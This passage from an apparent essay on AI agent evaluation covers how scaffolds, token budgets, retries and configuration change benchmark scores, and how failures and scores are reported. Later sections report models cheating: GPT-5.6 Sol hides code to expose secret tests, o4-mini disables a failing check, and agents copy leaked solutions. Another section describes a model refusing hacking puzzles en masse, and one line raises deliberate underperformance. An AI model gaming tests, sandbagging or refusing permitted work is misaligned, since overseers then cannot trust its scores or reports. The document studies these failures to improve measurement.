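Scaffolds also differ in their tools. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, whereas the other two add tools for searching and editing files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent also kills any command after 30 seconds by default, so an agent with a slow set of tests has to start them in the background and wait.

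Some scaffolds accept only one submission, while others let the agent try again and may report whether its last attempt was right. A scaffold can also repair an invalid action or end the run because of it, as the sample agent for ARC-AGI-3 does.

A run must stop when it reaches its limit on time, tokens or steps, and a single reply can have a limit too. In Liu and Han's larger test, Qwen3.8-27B solved 78.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, but only 70.1% in OpenCode. OpenCode's lower score coincided with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue.

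### Forgetting the rules of a game

The clearest case of a scaffold lowering scores is on ARC-AGI-3. Its games come without instructions, so an agent has to explore, infer the goal, and build its own model of how each game behaves, according to the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score compares the agent's actions with a human baseline, so an agent loses points when it repeats an experiment whose result it has forgotten.

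Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and examines 160 replays of their games. That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at the attempts of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's trouble to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each move. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

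Losing old observations hurts the agent here because it learns the rules from its own early moves. Suppose it finds on move 5 that touching a red tile opens a gate. If each picture of the game takes 4,000 characters, the conversation can hold at most 43 of them, so the evidence is gone by about move 50 in a game that can last hundreds of moves. The agent then has to discover the rule again unless a later note repeats it.

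OpenAI reran Sol with two general settings of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. One setting retains the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

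OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official scaffold removed reasoning that Sol had learned to rely on. The same generic scaffold can therefore handicap some models more than others. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each setting alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 25 points each one accounts for.

The right baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is 13.3%. The 7.8% score comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses a separate, non-public set of games, so comparing it with 38.3% would mix two sets of games as well as two scaffolds. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem when it compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%.

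François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. In his reply, reported by The Decoder, he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings available to every API user. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

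ARC Prize has a good reason to exclude custom scaffolds. In tests with Duke University, The Decoder reports, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly reflects what the scaffold's builders knew about the game. This objection doesn't apply to retained reasoning, which contains only what the model has worked out for itself.

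ARC Prize now tests models under both arrangements. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the non-public games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
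| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The scaffold also determines how much reasoning effort matters. In the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max more than tripled the score. Effort hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness, where the small differences may be chance because ARC Prize doesn't average over several runs.

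Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because an agent that doesn't reason privately loses less when the scaffold discards reasoning, but ARC Prize didn't test that explanation. Accuracy on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also often fell as reasoning effort increased.

ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should succeed under them. That is reasonable, but the score then depends on note-taking as well as learning. The human testers who set the baseline could remember their plans from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter harness matches their conditions more closely.

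### Larger budgets

An evaluator can also change a score by letting the same agent work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this for UK AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, with 12 models and seven benchmarks in all. In their main experiment, they ran six models on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which test cyberattack skills, they reused earlier results from a partly different group of models.

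Agents in the main experiment had between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, a scaffold that summarised old context, and up to 999 submissions. The scaffold reported whether each submission was correct in half of the runs, and confirmed only that the answer had been saved in the other half. Each agent attempted each task five times under each condition.

For every run i, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the final score s_i and the number of tokens κ_i the agent had used when it first reached that score. The average score at a budget of t tokens is then

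S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i × 1[κ_i ≤ t]

where N is the number of runs and the last factor is 1 if the agent reached its score within the budget and 0 otherwise. An ordinary benchmark result is a single point on this curve. The table compares the score at the budget evaluators typically use with the score at the end of the tested range.

| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
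| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

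The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because their budgets changed little. SWE-Bench Pro's budget didn't quite double, while that of Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold. HealthBench is better evidence that extra tokens sometimes don't help, because its budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely changed. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

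Small budgets can also hide progress from one generation of models to the next. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off fairly early, while most later models kept improving as they used more tokens. In a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Hacking tests have produced misleadingly low scores before. Successive papers in 2024 reported success rates of 29%, 72% and 95% on InterCode-CTF, an older set of hacking puzzles. The papers used partly different models, so the 66-point rise is not due to better elicitation alone. Still, someone who read only the first paper would have badly underestimated what agents could do by the end of that year.

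Retries raised scores on every benchmark in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment. The best result beat the first submission by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when they didn't. On TerminalBench, feedback mostly helped agents improve in fewer submissions. They achieved 90% of their eventual gain within 5 submissions with feedback and 14 without it.

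These scores give credit if any submission was correct. This suits claims about hacking better than claims about medical advice, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and discard the failures, while a patient who receives several answers can't easily pick out the best one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

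Evaluators can also spend a fixed budget on ten short runs instead of one long run, and count a problem as solved if any of the ten succeeds. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. A hard proof or program may need more work than a tenth of the budget allows.

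### Budgets that agents leave unspent

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve the instructions for a poem-writing model while a hidden judge scored the poems. Each score counted against a limited allowance. When the allowance was larger, the agent asked for more scores but left a larger share of the allowance unused.

A general prompt and a new scaffold together roughly doubled the final result at every budget. The prompt told the agent that a near-perfect result was possible and advised it to keep testing hypotheses. After each submission, the scaffold replaced the agent with a new one, which received a summary and all the files. Scaffolds that only demanded more work did less well. When agents had to use 95% of the budget before finishing, they wasted much of it on large, repetitive batches. When the scaffold repeatedly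 prompted them to work harder, agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually replied that they had nothing useful left to try.

Some of the improvement probably came from telling the agent that a near-perfect result was possible, which gave it a reason to continue. An evaluator can honestly say this only after someone has found such a result. In the terms used for hints, this statement gives a fact about the task, while the advice to test different hypotheses suggests a strategy. The experiment covers only one kind of task, with five judges, so the doubling may not carry over to other work.

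### Scaffold changes that make little difference

Most of the opposing evidence comes from tests of coding agents. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, with 15 minutes per attempt.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
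| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The scaffolds differed by at most 8 points (four tasks) in tasks solved, but their token use differed by a factor of about 40. OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so the difference in tokens came mainly from the amount of text in each turn. When agents failed in Goose, they mostly stopped without a solution. In OpenHands they more often submitted wrong work or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they more often ran out of time.

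A scaffold that uses 40 times as many tokens as another can cost less than 40 times as much, because providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. Liu and Han priced each kind of token separately. For the same model on the same tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest in some cases and three to four times as much in another.

Liu and Han ran seven models through Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They also reran many of the combinations unchanged, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination. A single comparison can therefore make two scaffolds appear to solve different tasks when the difference is mostly chance.

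No scaffold was best for every model. On a larger set of 447 tasks, average scores across four models differed by only 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). The difference was this small even though Claude Code gives the model long instructions and many tools, while mini-SWE-agent adds very little.

There were real exceptions, such as Qwen3.8-27B's lower score in OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode affects the other.

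Dan and colleagues found much the same with three open-weight models on 642 software tasks. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. These shares come from three fairly strong models on a test where most runs succeed, and they would probably be different with a weak model or a badly built scaffold.

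Two smaller results show how much the evidence varies. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two versions of one scaffold on another command-line benchmark and found differences from −1.5 to +2.25 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400. That drop is large, but it amounts to four tasks with one attempt each.

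Small tests can also miss real effects. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Vats and Golev's results are therefore compatible with a moderate effect on accuracy. The results from hundreds of tasks are much stronger evidence that common coding scaffolds usually perform similarly.

### When the choice matters most

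CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, doesn't fit that pattern. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark's faulty tasks and ran three models in several scaffolds. CORE-Agent is the scaffold built for the benchmark. The last column shows results with each developer's own product, which is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

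| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4, so it has no fixed value that an evaluator could subtract from a score. The dependence on the model is

[S(Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent) − S(Opus 4.6, OpenCode)] − [S(GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent) − S(GPT-5.4, OpenCode)] = 17.9 − (−33.3) = 51.2 points

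Scaffolds don't seem to help every model equally. Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 points in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by one task in each of the other two scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". The comparison is imperfect because reasoning settings also varied between some of the runs, but GPT-5.4 used the same setting when it scored 51.3% and when it scored 94.9%.

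The traces help explain GPT-5.4's low score. In CORE-Agent, it read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading the figure usually gave the right answer when the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when agents resorted to it after abandoning the code or giving up. Agents in CORE-Agent also rewrote broken programs more often instead of fixing the specific fault. On 26 tasks where some runs fixed the fault and others rewrote the program, fixes succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%.

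A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one scaffold, so picking the best scaffold for each task afterwards would give 100%. Some of that improvement is luck, because using several scaffolds gives the model several attempts at each task.

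Scaffold choice seems to matter most when the scaffold removes something the task requires and the agent has no way to replace it. ARC-AGI-3 requires a memory of earlier experiments, and an agent without files or code can keep only what the scaffold passes on. A coding agent that loses part of its conversation, however, can reread the files it has edited, run the tests again, or write a missing tool on the command line. This ability to recover probably explains much of why mini-SWE-agent scores about as well as far more elaborate scaffolds. That explanation is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied memory and file access together.

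Poor integration with the benchmark can cause equally large losses. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite models that lost up to 29 points when moved off the scaffold they were fine-tuned on, while models without that training varied much less. Large errors are therefore more likely on a new benchmark with a hastily written scaffold than on a mature coding benchmark with a widely used one.

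Stronger models are not always less sensitive to their scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in all three scaffolds, but GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 80 points depending on the scaffold, nearly twice GPT-5.4's difference on CORE-Bench. Astra could learn almost every game, so its score fell further when the scaffold discarded what it had learned.

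## What a zero shows and how to report a score

GPT-6 Astra scored 98.0% and 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and both scores are correct measurements. The high score shows that Astra can learn the games efficiently. The low score doesn't cast doubt on that, because it shows only that Astra played badly in one scaffold.

Likewise, one valid success on a single task shows that a system can do that task at least sometimes. A failure shows only that the tested configuration didn't do it in that run, and no number of failures directly rules out success in an untested configuration.

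A success is valid if the system did the work the task is supposed to require, and didn't guess, find the answer somewhere or exploit a faulty grader. One correct answer to a yes/no question is therefore almost no evidence that the system did the work, because it could easily be a lucky guess, while a correct 256-bit string can't be.

Whether it is enough to show that a model succeeds "at least sometimes" depends on the claim. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that for something like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising the rate further would matter much less. Similarly, an attacker who can retry may need only one success. A company that wants an agent to answer its customers, however, needs to know how often the agent succeeds.

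### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a system succeeds in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 failures in 20 runs, p is 13.9%. A system with a higher success rate than that would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests. (This bound is one-sided. A two-sided interval, like the one for Jo's nine copying attempts, would reach 17%.)

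| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers for all but the smallest tests.

A bound of 14% is not very reassuring, because if the true rate were that high, ten more attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time. Even after 100 failures, the success rate could still be 3%, and someone who made a few hundred attempts at that rate would likely succeed at least once.

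What the bound applies to also depends on how the runs are divided among tasks. Twenty runs of one task give a bound for that task only. One run on each of 20 tasks gives a bound on the average success rate for similar tasks, if the 20 are a fair sample of them. Five runs on each of four tasks give weaker evidence about similar tasks than one run on each of 20, because runs of the same task tend to fail together.

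Most importantly, the bound covers only the configuration that the evaluator tested. After 20,000 failures, the agent that always packs its bits in the opposite order from the grader's would have an upper bound of 0.015% on its success rate, but one sentence about the bit order could still raise its score to 100%. More runs make the estimate more precise only for the configuration tested.

A better use of the extra runs is to try configurations that remove likely causes of failure. One easy check is to give the agent the correct bits and ask it only to submit them in the required format. If it fails at that too, the zero is at least partly due to the output stage and doesn't show whether the agent can find the bits. Zeros and near-zeros become more convincing as they persist through such checks, as Haiku 4.5's Brainfuck score did.

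### Reading the failed runs

Transcripts, or traces, often show why an agent failed. In 2024, METR ran a simple agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ten times on each of 77 tasks. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR sorted these mistakes by the categories in its guidelines. It judged that 68 (45%) reflected real limits of the model, 78 (51%) were spurious, and so probably fixable with general elicitation, and 6 were tradeoffs.

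Bad reasoning was the most common mistake, occurring in 43 runs, followed by bad plans in 25. In 18 runs, the agent submitted an answer before it had enough information, long before it reached its token limit. One of the easiest tasks was to find the word that produces a given hash. In one run, the agent wrote a search program, ran it once and submitted "fence".

The figure of 78 doesn't mean that GPT-4o could have passed 78 more runs, because a run can contain several mistakes and correcting one may only expose the next. METR tested this on ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It rewound each run to that point and sampled new actions until one didn't have the flaw, then did the same whenever the flaw came back. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Of the six that still failed, half got stuck repeating much the same action until the tokens ran out.

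If fixes worked at that rate for all 78 spurious failures, they would rescue about 31 of the 152 runs. This estimate is based on only ten runs with one type of mistake, but it is probably closer to the truth than 78. The repair also relied on a person to reject bad actions. METR thinks a model could do this, because GPT-4 Turbo recognised the flaw in all 20 cases it was shown. But all 20 cases contained the flaw, so they don't show how often GPT-4 Turbo would reject a sound action.

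A larger review, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, found failures that had even less to do with ability. It covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times. One model, identified only as B4, wrote almost nothing but refusals in about 30% of its attempts. It usually typed them into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times across all 710 of its attempts. A pass rate counts the attempts filled with refusals as failures to solve the puzzle.

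Model B5 set off a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts. Three other models tended to give up, writing longer and longer messages and using their tools less. One farewell from model A1 begins, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". Two of the reasoning models hardly reasoned, although AISI had set their reasoning effort to high, so a report that listed only the setting would have misdescribed how they ran.

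AISI found these problems by reading a sample of failed transcripts to get ideas about what went wrong, counting messages and tool calls across the full set, and then searching for key phrases. It also had a language model check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved", which worked better than giving the model whole transcripts. Each check cost about £30 for ten failed transcripts from each of the nine models. AISI has since helped build Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts.

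AISI did not fix the problems and rerun the puzzles, so nobody knows how many more B4 would have solved. Calling a failure spurious is a prediction that a fix would work, and only a rerun can confirm it. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025), AISI's shorter account of the same study, concludes only that refusals and trouble with tools "may not indicate capability limitations".

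A model might also underperform deliberately, and its transcripts could then look like those of a model that lacks the ability.

Transcripts are harder to interpret when the task itself calls for judgement. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

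The evaluation designs are a recent case in which strong models scored zero. The score is useful evidence because designing evaluations is part of AI research and METR's staff know what a good design looks like. But no program can check whether a design is useful, so the score depends on the reviewers' standards and on how well the prompt explained them. An evaluator could test whether the prompt was the problem by giving the models several designs that the staff had accepted and several they had rejected, with reasons. If the models' new designs were still useless, a lack of ability would be a much more likely explanation.

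### Three views of what a score measures

People who accept all of this evidence can still disagree about what "capability" means, and their definition determines which of a model's scores they would put in a headline.

On the latent-property view, capability belongs to the model, and a test estimates it with some error, much as an exam estimates a student's knowledge. METR's time horizons are the best-known example. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times per task, mostly in one scaffold, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. Such a curve can be written as

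P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln t_50 − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, t_50 is the model's time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals t_50, the probability is 50%. The formula has no term for the prompt or scaffold.

The strongest support for leaving them out comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which compares five models on the same tasks in METR's old evaluation software, Vivaria, and its new software, Inspect.

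| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. But the five models ranked in the same order both times, and the best model's horizon was at least 30 times the worst one's. No model's horizon changed by much more than a factor of 1.5 when the software changed, so the models themselves must account for most of the gap between them.

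Time horizons rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis concludes more generally that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much.

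Uncertainty about the human times adds to the problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. So the latent-property view works well for trends and for comparing models that are far apart, but less well for a single model's horizon.

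It also works less well outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because the two kinds of horizon come from different work and methods, but a gap this large makes it hard to treat either number as simply the model's capability.

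The configuration view starts from the fact that nobody ever observes a model alone. Akata's title, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, sums up the position, and Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that "agent performance" has no single meaning. The best argument for this view is that a scaffold has no fixed effect that an evaluator could subtract to find the model's own contribution, as the CORE-Bench results showed.

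Evaluators expect scores to carry over to similar setups, and they often do, as with the common coding scaffolds. That expectation only makes sense if the model contributes something stable. If capability belonged strictly to the exact configuration, scores would be almost useless, because changing one word of the prompt would create a new system, and the old score would be no evidence about it.

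People who work on safety often hold a third view, that what matters is the best performance a realistic user could get. This is the reasoning behind METR's 2024 guidelines. AISI reasons similarly when it warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a protocol for elicitation experiments, which it presents as a way to calibrate risk assessments. For a user u, the relevant quantity is

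C(u) = max S(model, c), over all setups c that u could realistically build

with a correct grader throughout. The argument for this definition is that a person who wants to misuse a model chooses the configuration, and won't choose the one in which the model fails. An evaluator who reports a lower number has measured an obstacle that this person can remove.

Its weakness is that nobody can observe the maximum. Evaluators see only the setups they try, and they have to guess how much skill, money and time the user has. If they assume too much, the user does the work instead of the model. For example, someone who can write a good Brainfuck library can get Sonnet 4.6 to score 80%, but may not need Sonnet's help with the task.

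On the latent-property view, the agent in the packed-bytes example could solve the problem all along, so the zero was a measurement error. On the configuration view, the zero was correct for an agent that had to guess the bit order. A safety evaluator would use the score with the hint, because anyone who wanted the packed file would notice the problem and add the missing line.

The configuration view describes most accurately what a test measures, so a report should always include the full configuration. But this view is a poor guide to which claims a score can support. Claims about how dangerous a model is require testing it in the best realistic setup, and claims about the model in general require evidence that the result holds across several setups. A score from one configuration supports neither kind of claim, no matter how many runs it is based on.

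### When the best score is too high

Low scores are often misleading, but the highest score that anyone has found can also be wrong.

Suppose an evaluator tries ten setups on the same 40 tasks, with one run per task. All ten setups are equally good, and each run has a 50% chance of success. Because of chance, the measured scores have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 points

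On average, the highest of ten such scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The evaluator can therefore expect the top-scoring setup to score about 62%, even though it is no better than the others. Counting a task as solved if any of the ten setups solved it would give a score of 99.9%.

Each valid success still shows that the model can sometimes do that task, so the asymmetry between success and failure holds. The mistake is to treat 62% or 99.9% as the success rate someone would get with one setup on new tasks.

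The remedy is to choose the setup using one set of tasks, then measure the model on held-out tasks that played no part in the choice. This also exposes hints and prompts fitted to particular tasks. The evaluator should look at the held-out results only once, because using them to improve the setup would make the held-out tasks part of the choice.

Held-out tasks don't protect against cheating. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its own evaluation logs for runs that had passed in unintended ways. It found two main problems.

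Some agents found leaked solutions. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 passed three times and o3 once by finding solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already included the bug fix. CAISI also discovered that it had left the answer to one Cybench puzzle in a configuration file that agents could read.

Other agents satisfied the grader without doing the task. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it took the server down by sending it endless random data instead. On five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests but wouldn't have worked as a real fix. In one case, the bug made a built-in check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check.

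Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. All the models it examined tried to guess Cybench answers, and none guessed correctly. Five false passes in 498 change an average by about one percentage point. False passes matter far more for the claim that a system can do something at all, because that claim may depend on a single success. If a model has failed every task of some dangerous kind and then passes one, an evaluator should read that transcript before reporting anything.

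Cheating has become a bigger problem with some newer models. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating. *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a sensational article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives estimates of the time horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours.

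An invented example shows where such a range comes from. Out of 100 runs, an agent passes 50 honestly, fails 20 and cheats in 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 71% if the evaluator discards those runs. The agent might have solved some of the 30 tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The best solution is to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

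Extra elicitation can lead to cheating. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes a developer's scaffold in which one agent supervises others. The scaffold reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the developer then discovered that Sol had started to cheat. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a setup may score higher partly because it encourages shortcuts.

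Even when a model passes tests without cheating, its score can overstate how useful it is. In March 2026, METR found that the maintainers of the software in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the recent agents' fixes that passed the tests. A score based on those tests therefore doesn't show how often an agent's work is good enough to use.

### A reporting template

A good report shows which of these problems the evaluator checked for. The example below reports on an agent that recovers hidden bit strings from damaged files. The model and all the numbers are invented.

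| Item | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Can the agent recover the bits and deliver them as packed bytes? |
| Model | Model X, June version, high reasoning effort, average of 21,000 reasoning tokens per run |
| Scaffold | Command line and Python, no internet, summary of old context when the window fills |
| Prompt | Task text plus the hint in the results table; full text in an appendix |
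| Output format | Text file or packed bytes |
| Budget | 2 million tokens, one submission, no feedback |
| Grader | Exact match after removing a final newline from text files; reference solutions pass in both formats |
| Tasks | 20 for development and 40 held out, five runs of each |

The score report includes the average number of reasoning tokens because AISI found that a high reasoning setting doesn't guarantee that a model reasons much. The results for each format and hint go in a separate table.

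| Tasks | Output format | Hint | Successful runs (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Text | None | 82 of 100 |
| Development | Packed | None | 0 of 100 |
| Development | Packed | Irrelevant, same length | 0 of 100 |
| Development | Packed | Bit order and padding | 76 of 100 |
| Development | Packed | Bit order, padding and advice to check the bits as text | 80 of 100 |
| Held out | Text | None | 154 of 200 |
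| Held out | Packed | Bit order, padding and advice to check the bits as text | 148 of 200 |

The best packed setup scored 74% on the held-out tasks, compared with 80% on the development tasks. Text output dropped by a similar amount, from 82% to 77%, so the held-out tasks are probably a little harder, and choosing the best setup probably inflated its development score only slightly.

For packed output without a hint, the formula gives an upper bound of 3% if all 100 runs are independent. But the runs cover only 20 tasks, and the agent solved none of them. A more cautious evaluator would count tasks instead of runs and report a bound of 14% for similar tasks in that configuration.

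The last part of the report explains the failures and limits the claim.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Causes of the 100 failures with packed output and no hint | 79 had the right bits in the wrong order within each byte, 3 had another conversion error, 14 had wrong bits and 4 ran out of tokens |
| Output check | Given the correct bits, the agent packed them acceptably in 0 of 10 runs without the hint and 10 of 10 with it |
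| Cheating check | A program scanned all held-out passes and a person read 30 of them plus every flagged run; 3 runs had copied the answer from a leftover file and count as failures (75.5% if they counted as successes) |
| Claim supported | In this scaffold and within this budget, the agent recovers about three quarters of such bit strings and can deliver them as packed bytes once it knows the convention |
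| Not assessed | Longer files, other scaffolds, larger budgets, and the best result that a skilled user could get |

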